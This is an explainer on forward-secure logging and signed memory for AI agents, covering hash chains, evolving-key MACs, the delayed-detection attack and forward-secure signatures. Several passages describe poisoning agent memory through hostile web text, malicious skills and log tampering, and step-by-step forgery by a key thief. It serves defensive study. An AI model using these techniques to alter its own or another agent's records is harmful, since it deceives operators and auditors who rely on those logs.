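# Forward-secure logging and what survives the compromise of an agent's signing key

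## Signed memory and the theft of a signing key

Forward-secure logging prevents someone who steals today's key from forging yesterday's entries. The program that writes the log replaces its secret key at short intervals and destroys the old one. Cryptographers developed the idea in the late 1990s for ordinary computers. It matters again because AI agents, programs in which a language model calls tools in a loop to reach a goal, now keep long-term records and act on them.

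When such an agent stops and later restarts, the model has nothing from the earlier session except what the program loads from storage. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that four popular agents all keep this memory in plain text files, some for lasting lessons and some for daily notes, which the program feeds back into the model's prompt. Whoever edits those files can change what the agent does next. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) points out that a stored item may support a claim, shape a plan, fill in an argument of a tool call or justify a final answer.

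A restarted agent has no independent recollection to compare with the file, so it needs signatures to check it. If the agent signs each entry (one record in its memory or log), it can test on restart whether the entry came from the holder of its key and whether anyone has altered it since. The signer is the process that holds the key and authenticates new entries. The verifier is whoever checks them later, which may be the agent, its operator or an outside auditor.

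### The cryptographic tools

A cryptographic hash function turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. The same input always gives the same digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same digest or to recover an unknown input from its digest. Computing a digest takes no key, so anyone can do it.

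A hash chain links entries in order. Write *m*₁, *m*₂ and so on for the contents of the entries, H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data. Each entry then carries

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *m*ᵢ),

with some fixed starting value for *h*₀. Changing *m*₂ changes *h*₂, which changes *h*₃, and so on to the end. A verifier who has a trustworthy copy of the last digest can therefore detect a change anywhere before it.

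A Merkle tree serves a similar purpose with shorter proofs. The entries' digests form the leaves. The program hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one digest, the root, remains. Proving that entry 3 belongs to a tree of eight takes only three other digests: those of entry 4, the pair 1–2, and the group 5–8. With a chain, the verifier would have to go through the entries one by one.

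Neither structure involves a secret, but a message authentication code (MAC) does. A MAC is a short tag computed from a message and a secret key. The verifier recomputes the tag with the same key and compares the two, so anyone who can check a MAC can also make one. A digital signature avoids this by using two keys. The signer keeps the private key and signs with it, and can give the public key to anyone, because it can only be used to check signatures. Most of the agent systems described below use a signature scheme called Ed25519, which has 32-byte keys and 64-byte signatures.

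If the signer signs *h*ᵢ rather than *m*ᵢ alone, each signature covers the entire history up to that entry. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, used a MAC in place of the signature, so a verifier could check all earlier entries by authenticating one value.

### Eight entries and one stolen key

Suppose an agent that handles purchasing for a small firm writes eight entries. Entry 1 records the owner's rule that large payments need approval, entry 2 holds a supplier's bank account number, and the rest record orders, deliveries and payments. An attacker obtains the signing key between entries 5 and 6 (the compromise time), and the owner discovers the theft after entry 8 (the detection time).

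If the agent uses only a hash chain, an attacker with write access to the file can change the account number in entry 2 and recompute *h*₂ to *h*₅. Every link then matches, and the attacker needs no key. Several 2026 papers acknowledge this weakness in their agent designs. In *BioFirewall* (2026), which screens AI agents' work on genome design, an adversary who controls both the log and its verifier can rewrite the chain from any point and recompute it. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a defence for robots controlled by language models, likewise warns of an attacker who deletes the log or substitutes a new chain.

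Suppose the agent signs each *h*ᵢ with one fixed private key. Before the key is stolen, an intruder who can write to the file cannot produce a valid signature on the altered *h*₂. Once the key is stolen, the attacker can forge the whole log, including the part the agent wrote while the key was safe. The attacker composes new contents *m*′₁ to *m*′₅, computes *h*′₁ to *h*′₅ and signs each one. All five signatures verify under the owner's public key, since they are what the real signer would have produced for those contents. Timestamps inside the entries do not help, because the attacker chooses them too. The forgery takes five hashes and five signatures, which can be computed in milliseconds.

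An attacker who has the signing key but no access to the stored log must find another way to give the verifier a forged copy. On an ordinary computer, however, the key and the log are often stored in neighbouring directories, and an intruder who can read the key can frequently write to the log.

The theft also does harm even if the thief alters nothing. Once the theft is detected, the owner knows that somebody else could have produced any signature in the log. All eight signatures still verify, but they can no longer be used to tell the original history from an invented one. Revoking the key, which means telling verifiers to stop accepting it, invalidates the five honest entries along with the rest, unless an outside party recorded a digest of the log earlier.

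### A copied key, a controlled signer, and hostile text

People use the word "compromise" for at least three different events, and the defences against them have little in common.

The simplest case is a copied key. Hudson Rock, a cybersecurity company, documented malware that took files from the machine of a user of OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent. The files included the agent's memory and the private key that the device used for pairing and signing. The malware had no component aimed at agents. According to The Hacker News (February 2026), it was probably a variant of Vidar, a credential stealer in circulation since 2018, and it picked up the files in a broad sweep for certain extensions and directory names. OpenClaw's key authenticated the device rather than individual memories, so this was not forgery of a signed log, but it shows how easily malware can take a key along with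 the records stored beside it. After such a theft, the real signer keeps running and the thief can sign too. In the purchasing example, entries 6 to 8 might therefore be genuine, forged or a mixture.

Control of the signing process is worse for new entries. An attacker who runs the signer, or tells it what to sign, may never need to see the key. A hardware chip that does not release the private key cannot prevent this, because the attacker can request signatures from it, including signatures on a rewritten past if the key has not changed. Schneier and Kelsey observed that once an attacker has the logging machine, the attacker can make it write anything, and no security measure can protect those entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes the same limit for AI agents. Its system can preserve the history from before the takeover but cannot guarantee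 that later entries are true.

A controlled signer can also deceive by leaving things out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment on the harness, the software that runs an agent. A hash chain over the harness's log of its own activity flagged none of 28 planted omissions and fabrications, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28. The chain missed them because it was computed over a record that was false from the start.

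Hostile text requires no theft at all. An attacker puts misleading material on a web page or in a document; the agent reads it and stores a summary; the signer, working correctly with a key nobody has stolen, signs the summary. Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, tested how far signatures help here. Their test harness compared three memory attacks against a baseline with a signature on every entry and a Merkle tree over the log. The baseline stopped poisoned entries from a writer whose key was not on the approved list. It failed when the poison arrived through a route the agent treated as legitimate, and failed again when the agent itself wrote the harmful entry after summarising hostile sources. (MemLineage's own defence tracks which earlier entries influenced a new one.)

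*MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) gives a larger example. Its memory system took in 500 passages that attackers had crafted to produce wrong answers. The system's cryptographic checks correctly authenticated every one, because they test a passage's integrity and not its truth. A separate classifier then labelled the passages as probable poison. With those labels switched off, poison reached the top five search results for 94 of 100 questions, and the share of correct answers fell to 40%, compared with 71% without the attack.

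Forward security protects past entries when an attacker copies the signing key or takes control of the signer. In both cases the attacker gets only the key in use at that moment, which cannot be used to forge entries 1 to 5 if the signer has already destroyed the keys that authenticated them. Forward security does not protect against hostile text. If entry 3 in the purchasing log came from a fraudulent web page, a forward-secure log will preserve it as well as it preserves the legitimate entries.

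### How agents protect their memory in 2026

Key theft is not yet the main worry for most deployed agents. Pirch and colleagues attacked OpenClaw and three similar systems: IronClaw, a security-focused reimplementation; Nanobot, a deliberately small one; and NemoClaw, which wraps OpenClaw in a restricted container. They assumed an attacker with no direct access to the machine, who could only send the agent messages or get it to install a malicious skill (an add-on package of instructions and tools). A malicious skill wrote directly into the memory of OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw; the test did not apply to IronClaw. Tampering with log files through messages succeeded against every system except Nanobot. The logs are typically simple JSON text files, which malicious tools can overwrite.

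*Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers on agent security and neighbouring fields, and named the integrity of persistent memory among the weak spots. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) called integrity protection "nearly absent" from existing agent systems, and found that only two of the approaches it surveyed offered tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records. Delay does not seem to be the obstacle. The paper cites a gateway called Aegis that checks each tool call against policy and writes a signed, hash-chained record, with a median overhead of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond.

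Nian and colleagues also grade the strength of protection on a scale that runs from none through append-only and hash-chained to signed, the highest grade. A log signed with one key that has been on the same disk for two years gets the same grade as a log whose old keys no longer exist, even though someone who stole the key could rewrite the entire first log.

Most proposals that sign agent memory keep each key in use until somebody acts. In MemLineage, each writer (the user, the agent, a tool) has its own Ed25519 key pair, which changes only when the operator makes an explicit update call. Ouyang and Hou exclude stolen keys from their threat model. MutMem divides time into signer epochs, each covering the period in which one key is in use, and its verifier rejects signatures from a revoked epoch. This helps once a theft is discovered, but Saidi acknowledges that until then a stolen key can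 authorise malicious changes, and recovering from the theft is not among the system's goals.

Other designs try to make the key harder to reach. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) moves the key that signs records of tool calls into a process separate from the agent and strips signing secrets from the environment of the tools it launches. In a test of 100 unauthorised memory writes, half of them with forged keys, the software blocked all 100. If the key is stored in a file, the signing process must run under its own user account or in a container, because otherwise other programs run by the same user can read the key. The memory-signing keys are all derived from a single master seed, so anyone who copies the seed can recreate them. The log of tool calls can optionally continue under a replacement key. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) goes further and puts the policy, the keys and the log on a different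 machine from the agent. Users authenticate their messages with MAC keys issued at enrolment, while the log is a plain hash chain. Kodathala accepts that a full compromise of that machine defeats the design.

A system can use many keys and still lack forward security, which requires that nothing left on the machine can regenerate the old ones. Agent Flight Recorder derives a fresh encryption key for each batch of events and for each event within it, but all of these keys come from one master secret that the operator retains. The keys also keep the contents private without authenticating them.

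*Notarized Agents* (2026) addresses the gap directly by having the outside services an agent calls, rather than the agent itself, sign receipts for its actions. Taking over the agent is therefore not enough to forge a receipt. If someone steals a service's key, receipts logged before the theft remain acceptable and those logged after the key is revoked do not, so the thief can forge receipts between the theft and the revocation. The paper describes this protection as weaker than perfect forward security but the best the design can do without changing the key at every call, which it says has its own drawbacks. Schneier and Kelsey's logging machine changes its key after every entry, which takes one additional hash each time.

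## Forward integrity and the first evolving-key logs

Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, defined what a log with changing keys should achieve and proved that a simple construction achieves it. The first version of their paper dates to 1998, the same year Schneier and Kelsey presented a fuller protocol, with encryption and rules for opening and closing a log. In a message quoted by Travis H. in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey wrote that at least two others had apparently arrived at the idea independently.

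### The game that defines forward integrity

Cryptographers usually define security as a game. They specify what an attacker may ask for and what counts as winning, and they call a scheme secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. In the game for an ordinary MAC, which uses one secret key, the attacker gets tags on any messages it chooses and wins by producing a valid tag on a different message. A MAC that is secure in this game is called unforgeable.

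Bellare and Yee added the passage of time and a break-in. Their game has numbered stages, or epochs, and runs as follows.

1. The signer and the verifier share a random secret, from which the signer derives the key for epoch 1.
2. In each epoch the attacker asks the signer for tags on messages of the attacker's choice, and sees each tag before choosing the next message.
3. The attacker then either lets the signer move on to the next epoch, with a new key, or breaks in.
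4. On breaking in during epoch *j*, the attacker receives everything the signer holds at that moment: the current key and whatever the signer needs to derive later keys.
5. The attacker names an earlier epoch *i*, with *i* < *j*, and presents a message and a tag. The attacker wins if the tag is valid for epoch *i* and the signer never tagged that message in that epoch.

A scheme has forward integrity if every feasible attacker has only a negligible chance of winning the game. The attacker may choose the messages, because anyone who can send the purchasing agent an invoice can get text of their choosing into its log. The attacker may also choose when to break in after seeing earlier tags, because a real intruder can watch for weeks first. Forgeries in the current epoch do not count, because anyone who holds the current key can make them.

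An attacker can win this game every time against a MAC with a fixed key, even if the MAC is unforgeable in the ordinary sense. The attacker breaks in during epoch 2, receives the key, and uses it to tag a false message for epoch 1. *KYA* (2026), an audit layer for AI agents, has this weakness. It records an agent's prompts, responses and tool calls in a chain of tags made with HMAC, the standard way of building a MAC from a hash function. Its designers cite both founding papers and acknowledge that the first version's use of a single key is a limitation.

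Forward integrity also differs from forward secrecy, the better-known property that a key stolen today cannot decrypt yesterday's messages. If the purchasing agent keeps its memory as readable text with a forward-secure tag on each entry, a thief can read every supplier's account number but cannot change one without detection. For an agent's memory, integrity is often more urgent than secrecy, since a false account number can send money to the wrong place.

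Forward integrity does not stop an attacker from erasing the log. The log is an ordinary file, so anyone with write access can overwrite or delete it. In the security game that defines forward integrity, the attacker wins only by producing a false entry that passes the check, and destroying true entries does not count as a win.

The game considers one message at a time, so a thief who swaps, repeats or removes log entries has not forged a tag. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, therefore require stream integrity, meaning that nobody can insert, alter, reorder or delete entries without detection. With forward-secure stream integrity, an attacker still cannot tamper undetected in any of these four ways with entries written before the compromise. They credit Bellare and Yee with first defining this property.

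*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes Nitro, a logger for operating-system events, and defines a property called forward authenticity that applies to a whole sequence of messages. In the security game, the attacker chooses a list of messages, the signer tags them, and the attacker then receives the signer's current key and state. The attacker wins by presenting a different list that passes verification. A list that begins with all the original messages in order and then continues does not count, because nothing can stop an attacker from adding entries after the break-in. A shortened list does count, so the definition also covers truncation, the removal of the most recent entries.

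### Bellare and Yee's construction

Bellare and Yee built their scheme on a pseudorandom generator, an algorithm that turns a short random seed into a long string that nobody can feasibly tell from a random one. Theirs works in steps. At each step it takes the current state *S*ᵢ₋₁ and produces a key and a new state:

(*K*ᵢ, *S*ᵢ) = G(*S*ᵢ₋₁).

The signer then erases *S*ᵢ₋₁. It uses *K*ᵢ to make tags during epoch *i*, erases that key when the epoch ends, and runs G again on *S*ᵢ. The verifier keeps a copy of the first state, *S*₀, and can derive every key from it. The generator is forward-secure if all the keys from earlier epochs still look random to someone who sees the current state.

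A block cipher such as AES is enough to build one. AES takes a 128-bit key and a 128-bit block of data and produces another 128-bit block. The signer uses the old state as the cipher key and encrypts two fixed blocks, 0 and 1:

*S*ᵢ = AES(*S*ᵢ₋₁, 0) and *K*ᵢ = AES(*S*ᵢ₋₁, 1).

Each step therefore takes two cipher calls. A thief who obtains *S*ᵢ and *K*ᵢ has the AES outputs for two known input blocks. To go back one epoch, the thief would have to find the AES key that produced them, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying keys one by one.

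The proof turns this into two bounds. Write *n* for the number of epochs and *t* for the attacker's computing effort, measured in AES operations. Let ε(AES) be the attacker's advantage in telling AES under a random key from a truly random function, and ε(gen) the advantage in telling the generator's earlier keys from random ones after seeing the current state. Then

ε(gen) ≤ 2*n* · ε(AES).

The factor *n* is there because the proof replaces AES with a random function one epoch at a time, and the attacker might notice each replacement. The factor 2 is there because the proof goes through the epochs twice, first to replace both the keys and the state with random values, then to restore the real state that the thief sees. If trying keys is the best attack on AES, ε(AES) is about *t*/2¹²⁸, and the attacker's chance against the generator is at most about 2*nt*/2¹²⁸.

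The second bound concerns the tags. Let ε(MAC) be the chance of forging a tag under one random key that the attacker never sees, and ε(log) the chance of winning the forward-integrity game. Then

ε(log) ≤ ε(gen) + *n* · ε(MAC).

To see why, imagine replacing all the earlier keys with independent random ones. An attacker whose success rate changed as a result would have broken the generator, which accounts for the first term. After the replacement, the stolen state has no connection with the earlier keys, so a forgery in epoch *i* is an ordinary forgery against an ordinary MAC. The attacker has up to *n* such keys to try, which accounts for the second term. (Both bounds allow the attacker slightly more computing time on the right-hand side, for running the simulation.)

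If an agent changes its key every second for a year, *n* is about 2²⁵. For an attacker who can perform 2⁶⁰ AES operations, the first term is then about 2⁸⁶/2¹²⁸, or one chance in 4 trillion. If trying 128-bit keys is also the best attack on the MAC, the second term adds half that amount. Security declines only in proportion to the number of epochs, so changing the key often reduces it only slightly.

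These bounds depend on a generator that nobody can run backwards, and a generator can produce random-looking output without having that property. Bellare and Yee's counterexample was RC4, a stream cipher in wide use at the time. Its state is a shuffled table of the numbers 0 to 255 with two pointers, *i* and *j*. Each step adds 1 to *i*, adds the table's *i*-th number to *j*, swaps the numbers at the two positions, and outputs a number from the table. A thief who has the state can undo a step by swapping the two numbers back, subtracting the *i*-th number from *j*, and then subtracting 1 from *i*. Repeating this recovers every earlier output. If a signer took its keys from RC4, erasing each key on time would not protect it, because the thief could recompute them all from the current state.

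The log also needs sequence numbers and end-of-epoch markers. Each entry carries a sequence number, and the signer computes the tag over both the number and the contents. If a thief swaps two entries or removes one from the middle, the verifier will find numbers out of order or missing. The thief cannot correct the numbers, because that would take new tags under a key that no longer exists. At the end of each epoch, the signer adds an end marker, tags it with the epoch's key, and only then erases the key. Without these markers, if the numbering restarted with each epoch, a thief could remove the last few entries of an old epoch undetected. The markers also let the verifier distinguish an epoch in which nothing happened from one whose entries someone has deleted.

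Suppose the purchasing agent changes its key every hour, and writes entries 1 to 3 in the first hour, 4 to 6 in the second, and 7 and 8 in the third. A thief steals *K*₂ and *S*₂ in the second hour, between entries 5 and 6. Entries 1 to 3 are safe, including the supplier's account number in entry 2 and the marker that closes the first hour. But the thief can rewrite entries 4 and 5, which the agent wrote honestly before the theft, because the agent had not yet erased the key it used for them.

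### Schneier and Kelsey's log

Schneier and Kelsey designed their log for devices that their owners could not fully trust, such as electronic wallets, secure cameras and computers that record network intrusions. They also mentioned "mobile computing agents", programs that ran on other people's machines and might have to keep a log under a hostile operator. The design has a logging machine, which an attacker might eventually take over, and a trusted machine in a secure place, which the logging machine can reach only occasionally. A third party, the partly trusted verifier, may read some entries but must not be able to change any.

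The logging machine starts with a secret authentication key and replaces it after every entry, using a hash function:

*A*ⱼ₊₁ = H("Increment Hash" ‖ *A*ⱼ).

The logger overwrites *A*ⱼ as soon as it has the next key, so an epoch lasts for exactly one entry. Anyone who holds an old key can compute the next, as Schneier and Kelsey explain in their patent, *Event auditing system*, but nobody can compute an earlier key from a later one.

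To write entry *j*, the machine takes the data *D*ⱼ and a code *W*ⱼ for the type of entry, and goes through these steps:

1. It derives an encryption key, *K*ⱼ = H("Encryption Key" ‖ *W*ⱼ ‖ *A*ⱼ). (This key has a different purpose from Bellare and Yee's *K*ᵢ, which makes tags.)
2. It encrypts the data with *K*ⱼ to obtain the ciphertext *C*ⱼ, and erases *K*ⱼ.
3. It extends a hash chain, *Y*ⱼ = H(*Y*ⱼ₋₁ ‖ *C*ⱼ ‖ *W*ⱼ).
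4. It makes a tag on the chain value, *Z*ⱼ = MAC(*A*ⱼ, *Y*ⱼ).
5. It stores *W*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, *Y*ⱼ and *Z*ⱼ as the entry, computes *A*ⱼ₊₁ and destroys *A*ⱼ.

Both derived keys are made by hashing *A*ⱼ, but with different labels, so the trusted machine can give a verifier *K*₃, which decrypts entry 3 but cannot be used to make tags. The type code limits which entries a verifier can read. If a verifier who may read deliveries but not payments reports a payment entry as a delivery to obtain its key, the trusted machine computes the key from the wrong code, and the result does not decrypt the entry.

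Opening the log takes two messages. The logging machine generates the first key, *A*₀, signs it along with a timestamp and other details, encrypts the package for the trusted machine and sends it. It copies the encrypted message into the log as the first entry and keeps no readable copy of *A*₀. The trusted machine checks the message and returns a signed hash of what it received, which the logging machine also records. If no valid reply arrives by a deadline, the logging machine writes an abnormal-closure entry and stops. Without this rule, a thief could delete an entire log and pretend that the start-up had failed.

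To close the log, the machine writes a final entry with a timestamp and destroys its last keys. In their patent, Schneier and Kelsey describe this entry as the machine's promise that, if nobody has compromised it, it has deleted the last authentication key. Someone who breaks in afterwards finds no key. An intruder also cannot cut the log short and write a false closing entry at an earlier position, because that requires the old key for that position. If an agent's memory grows indefinitely, its log never reaches this closed state unless the agent closes it from time to time, perhaps each night, and opens a new one.

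### What the thief of the sixth key can compute

In the purchasing example, suppose the start-up records come first, so that *A*₁ authenticates entry 1. The agent writes five entries and destroys *A*₁ to *A*₅ as it goes. The thief then copies everything on the machine: the five stored entries and the key *A*₆.

| Value | Entries 1 to 5 | Entries 6 to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication key *A* | Cannot compute: would have to invert the hash | Has *A*₆, and hashes it to get *A*₇ and *A*₈ |
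| Encryption key *K* | Cannot compute, so cannot read the entries | Can compute, so can read and write entries |
| Chain value *Y* | Can recompute for any contents, since it takes no key | Can compute |
| Tag *Z* | Can copy or delete the old tags, but cannot tag a new chain value | Can make a valid tag for any contents |

Suppose the thief wants to change the account number in entry 2. Without *K*₂, the thief can replace the ciphertext, but the replacement will normally decrypt to nonsense, and Schneier and Kelsey advise giving the data enough structure for a reader to notice. A stream cipher protects less well, because a thief who knows the old account number can flip chosen bits of the ciphertext to change that number to another. The tag would still expose the change, since any change to *C*₂ changes *Y*₂, and the old *Z*₂ does not match the new value. Making a matching tag requires *A*₂,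 which no longer exists on the machine.

Schneier and Kelsey's encryption suits wallets and cameras, which write log entries and never read them back, but an agent has to read its memory after every restart. Once its machine has destroyed *K*₁ to *K*₅, neither the machine nor the thief can decrypt entries 1 to 5. The agent must therefore either keep the entries readable and rely on the tags alone, or ask the trusted machine for decryption keys after each restart. If the entries are readable, the thief can write any account number into entry 2, and only the tags can reveal the change.

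### One key per entry or one per epoch

The eight-entry example shows the main difference between the two schemes. The theft exposed entries 4 and 5 with hourly keys, but neither with a new key for each entry. A per-entry scheme leaves an honest entry open to forgery only if the attacker breaks in after the machine starts writing the entry and before it replaces the key. Schneier and Kelsey note in a footnote that an attacker who arrives before the key changes learns *A*ⱼ and can alter or delete entry *j*.

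Changing the key at every entry also helps protect the order of the entries. *Secure Logging with Security against Adaptive Crash Attack* (2019) points out that nobody can reorder entries that each have their own key, because each tag is valid only in its own position. All the entries within one of Bellare and Yee's longer epochs share a key, so sequence numbers must protect their order instead.

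Time-based epochs have the advantage of advancing even when nothing happens. Bellare and Yee's signer closes each epoch on schedule, and its markers show how many epochs have passed. In a per-entry log, the key stays in place until the next event. If the purchasing agent writes entry 5 on Friday and entry 6 on Monday, *A*₆ remains on the disk all weekend. This doesn't endanger earlier entries, but nothing in the log shows that the agent was still running on Sunday. A designer can combine the two approaches by changing the key after each entry and writing a marker at fixed times.

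The schemes also differ in how much of a damaged log can still be verified. In Bellare and Yee's log, each tag covers one numbered entry, so if someone corrupts entry 2, the verifier can still confirm entries 1, 3, 4 and 5. In Schneier and Kelsey's, each tag covers the chain up to that point. If the thief changes entry 2 and recomputes the chain, the tags on entries 3, 4 and 5 also fail, even though those entries are intact. They can be verified again only if someone supplies the original entry 2 or its chain value, for example from a backup.

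The two designs also differ in how much their designers proved. Bellare and Yee keep the state that produces future keys separate from the key that makes tags, and their bounds depend on that separation. Schneier and Kelsey use *A*ⱼ both to make the tag and to derive the next key, and they give no proof. Assuming only that the hash function is one-way would not be enough for a proof, because one-wayness rules out recovering the whole of an old key but not learning something useful about it. The usual remedy is to assume that the hash function behaves like a random function. Nobody has a practical attack that exploits the double use of *A*ⱼ with a modern hash such as SHA-256, but a new design has little reason not to separate the two as Bellare and Yee do.

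Overhead is a weak argument against changing the key at every entry. Operating systems produce far more log entries than agents do, and loggers for them already do this. Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier system, KennyLoggings, that gives each operating-system event its own forward-secure tag. It saves time by computing about 3.2 megabytes of keys in advance. They criticise this because a larger store of secrets leaves more to leak. Their own system also updates its key after every message but needs only 1.2 kilobytes of secret state on a machine with 36 processor cores. One extra hash per entry would not noticeably slow an agent that writes a few entries a minute.

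### The delayed-detection attack

Schneier and Kelsey wanted verification to work over a slow connection. The verifier gets a copy of the log, checks that each chain value follows from the one before, and sends only the last chain value and its tag to the trusted machine. The trusted machine hashes *A*₀ forward to get the last key and checks that single tag. They argue that a correct MAC on any chain value is "essentially a MAC on all previous entries as well".

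Ma and Tsudik found an attack on this shortcut. If the purchasing log's contents are readable and the trusted machine has received no entries since start-up, the thief, who now controls the agent's machine, can carry it out as follows.

1. The thief changes the account number in entry 2 and recomputes the chain, giving *Y*′₂, *Y*′₃, *Y*′₄ and *Y*′₅.
2. The thief leaves the old tags *Z*₂ to *Z*₅ where they are, having no means of replacing them.
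3. For entry 6 the thief computes *Y*′₆ from *Y*′₅ and makes a valid tag on it with *A*₆. Entries 7 and 8 follow in the same way, with *A*₇ and *A*₈.
4. An auditor obtains the log, confirms that all eight links of the chain match, and sends *Y*′₈ and *Z*′₈ to the trusted machine.
5. The trusted machine derives *A*₈ and finds the tag correct. The auditor accepts the false account number.

Schneier and Kelsey's argument holds only if the honest signer made the last tag. That tag authenticates the whole chain before it, but after the break-in the thief can also make a last tag for any chain. Nobody has checked the four tags that no longer match, although they are still in the file.

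To detect the alteration, the trusted machine checks every tag. It derives each key in turn and compares *Z*₁ with MAC(*A*₁, *Y*₁), *Z*₂ with MAC(*A*₂, *Y*′₂), and so on. The first comparison succeeds and the second fails, because the honest agent made *Z*₂ for the original *Y*₂. To pass the second comparison, the thief would have to forge a tag under *A*₂, which forward integrity rules out. The scan also shows that entry 1 is sound and that the alteration begins at entry 2.

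Ma and Tsudik call the attack "delayed detection" because they expect the trusted machine to notice the alteration once it has the full log and scans all the tags. They add that Schneier and Kelsey never mention such a scan. Detection may never happen, because Schneier and Kelsey's instructions for checking a complete and closed log also refer only to the hash chain and the final tag. If a programmer followed them exactly, and the thief kept control long enough to write the closing entry, the trusted machine would accept the false log permanently. Entries it had received before the break-in would be safe if it compared the new copy with the old.

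The scan adds only one MAC per entry to the computation, because the trusted machine already has to derive all the keys to check the last tag. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) lists this derivation as a drawback of the Schneier–Kelsey design, since checking entry *j* requires every key from the first onwards and the work grows in proportion to the length of the log. The larger overhead is in communication, since the verifier must send every chain value and tag instead of one pair. With 256-bit values, that is 64 bytes per entry, or 64 megabytes for a log of a million entries. This would have been a burden for the telephone lines that Schneier and Kelsey considered in 1998, but it is a small one today.

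Ma and Tsudik extend the criticism to Bellare and Yee's scheme, because its verifiers also need help from whoever holds the shared secret. The scheme does share the dependence on a trusted machine, but the attack on the last tag does not carry over so easily, because that tag covers only its own entry and a verifier has no reason to think it authenticates the others.

### What an evolving key cannot protect

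Schneier and Kelsey state the limits of their method in their opening pages, the first being that it does not protect entries written after a takeover. A later sentence in their paper seems to contradict this by saying that the thief cannot create future entries. It must be a slip, since the thief holds *A*₆ and needs nothing else to write entry 6. In the purchasing example, the thief can record an invented delivery as entry 6 and an invented approval as entry 7, and both will pass every check described so far. Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, define forward integrity with the same boundary. Events are tamper-evident if they came before the logger began to misbehave, though there may be nobody else who knows when that was.

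Their second limit is that cryptography cannot prevent a thief from wiping the file. Preventing that takes a medium that cannot be overwritten, such as a writable CD-ROM or a paper printout. Schneier and Kelsey recall that Cliff Stoll, who tracked an intruder through a network in the 1980s, attached a printer to a computer for this purpose. An evolving key can only reveal that entries are missing, and only when the logging machine next communicates with the trusted one. If the purchasing agent's owner never compares the log with anything outside the machine, the owner cannot tell whether an empty directory is the result of a disk failure or a theft. Truncation, the removal of entries from the end of the log, is harder to detect than removal from the middle, and Bellare and Yee proposed a separate test for it.

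Because of both limits, Schneier and Kelsey conclude that a logging machine with a fast, reliable and constant connection to the trusted machine should simply send each entry there as soon as it is written, before an attacker can change it. Evolving keys are for protecting entries between contacts. The designer has to weigh how often the machine can report against how often someone might break into it. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that a machine attackers take over every minute should report once or twice a minute, while one they rarely reach can report much less often. Most AI agents are online nearly all the time because they call models and tools over a network, so they could send out their entries far more often than an electronic wallet could. The evolving key still protects the entries they have not yet sent.

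Another limit of both schemes is that they use MACs, so anyone who holds *A*₀ or *S*₀ can forge the whole log as well as check it. *EmLog* (2017) lists it as a shortcoming of both schemes that a third party cannot authenticate the entries without the secret that the logging machine and the verifier share. If the purchasing firm holds *A*₀ and disputes a payment with a supplier, the supplier has no reason to accept the log as evidence.

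An agent that relies on its own memory cannot check that memory by itself whenever it restarts. After entry 8, for example, it holds only *A*₉ and cannot use it to verify the entries it has already written. If it kept *A*₁ to verify them, a thief could steal *A*₁ and rewrite the whole log. The agent therefore has to send its memory to the trusted machine and wait for an answer before it can safely act on that memory.

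## Forward-secure signatures that anyone can check

The purchasing agent could check its own memory after a restart if it had a key that verifies entries but cannot make them. With a MAC, anyone who has the secret needed to check the log can also rewrite it, so evolving the key does not protect the log if the agent keeps that secret on its own disk.

The agent can either rely on an outside verifier, which must be honest and reachable at every restart, or replace the MAC with a digital signature and keep only the public key for checking. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) takes the second approach and separates creating a log from verifying it.

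### One public key and a changing private key

Ross Anderson suggested forward-secure signatures in a 1997 lecture, and Bellare and Miner (1999), in *A forward-secure digital signature scheme*, gave the formal definition. Such a scheme has four procedures:

1. Key generation produces a public key, which never changes, and the private key for the first epoch.
2. Updating turns the private key for epoch *j* into the one for epoch *j* + 1 and erases the old one.
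3. Signing takes an entry, the current private key and the epoch number, and produces a signature that includes the number.
4. Verification takes the public key, the entry, the signature and the epoch number, and accepts or rejects.

The security game is the same as Bellare and Yee's game for MACs, except that the attacker asks for signatures instead of tags and has the public key from the start.

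The epoch number has to be part of what the signature proves. Otherwise a thief who stole the key in epoch 6 could sign a false account number and label it epoch 2. With the epoch number included, the owner can tell verifiers after a theft to reject everything from epoch 6 onwards, and the earlier signatures stay valid. The epoch number only identifies a key, so to connect epoch 6 with a date, the verifier needs to know when the log began and how often the key changes.

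Public verification also helps in a dispute. The supplier, who had no reason to accept a MAC-protected log, can check a signed one without the purchasing firm's help. Malkin, Micciancio and Miner (2002), in *Efficient Generic Forward-Secure Signatures with an Unbounded Number of Time Periods*, point out that with an ordinary signature, a dishonest signer can leak the private key on purpose and then disown a document by blaming a thief. Leaking a forward-secure key casts doubt only on signatures from the current epoch and later ones. But the supplier still has to trust that the firm erased its old keys, because a firm that secretly kept the first private key can rewrite the entire log.

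### A chain of certificates

A signer can get forward security from any ordinary signature scheme by using many key pairs. In Anderson's version, the signer generates all the key pairs in advance and erases each private key after use. An agent that changes its key every hour for a year would start with 8,760 private keys, or about 280 kilobytes with Ed25519. Hugo Krawczyk later reduced the secret storage to a single key by generating the private keys from an evolving seed, but the signer still had to store a certificate for every epoch. Those certificates are not secret, but Malkin and colleagues warn that an attacker who alters them can stop the signer from producing valid signatures.

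With a certificate chain, the signer avoids the stockpile by making each key pair only when it needs one. If the purchasing agent used a new key for every entry, it would work as follows.

1. It generates the key pair (*pk*₁, *sk*₁) and gives the public key *pk*₁ to the owner.
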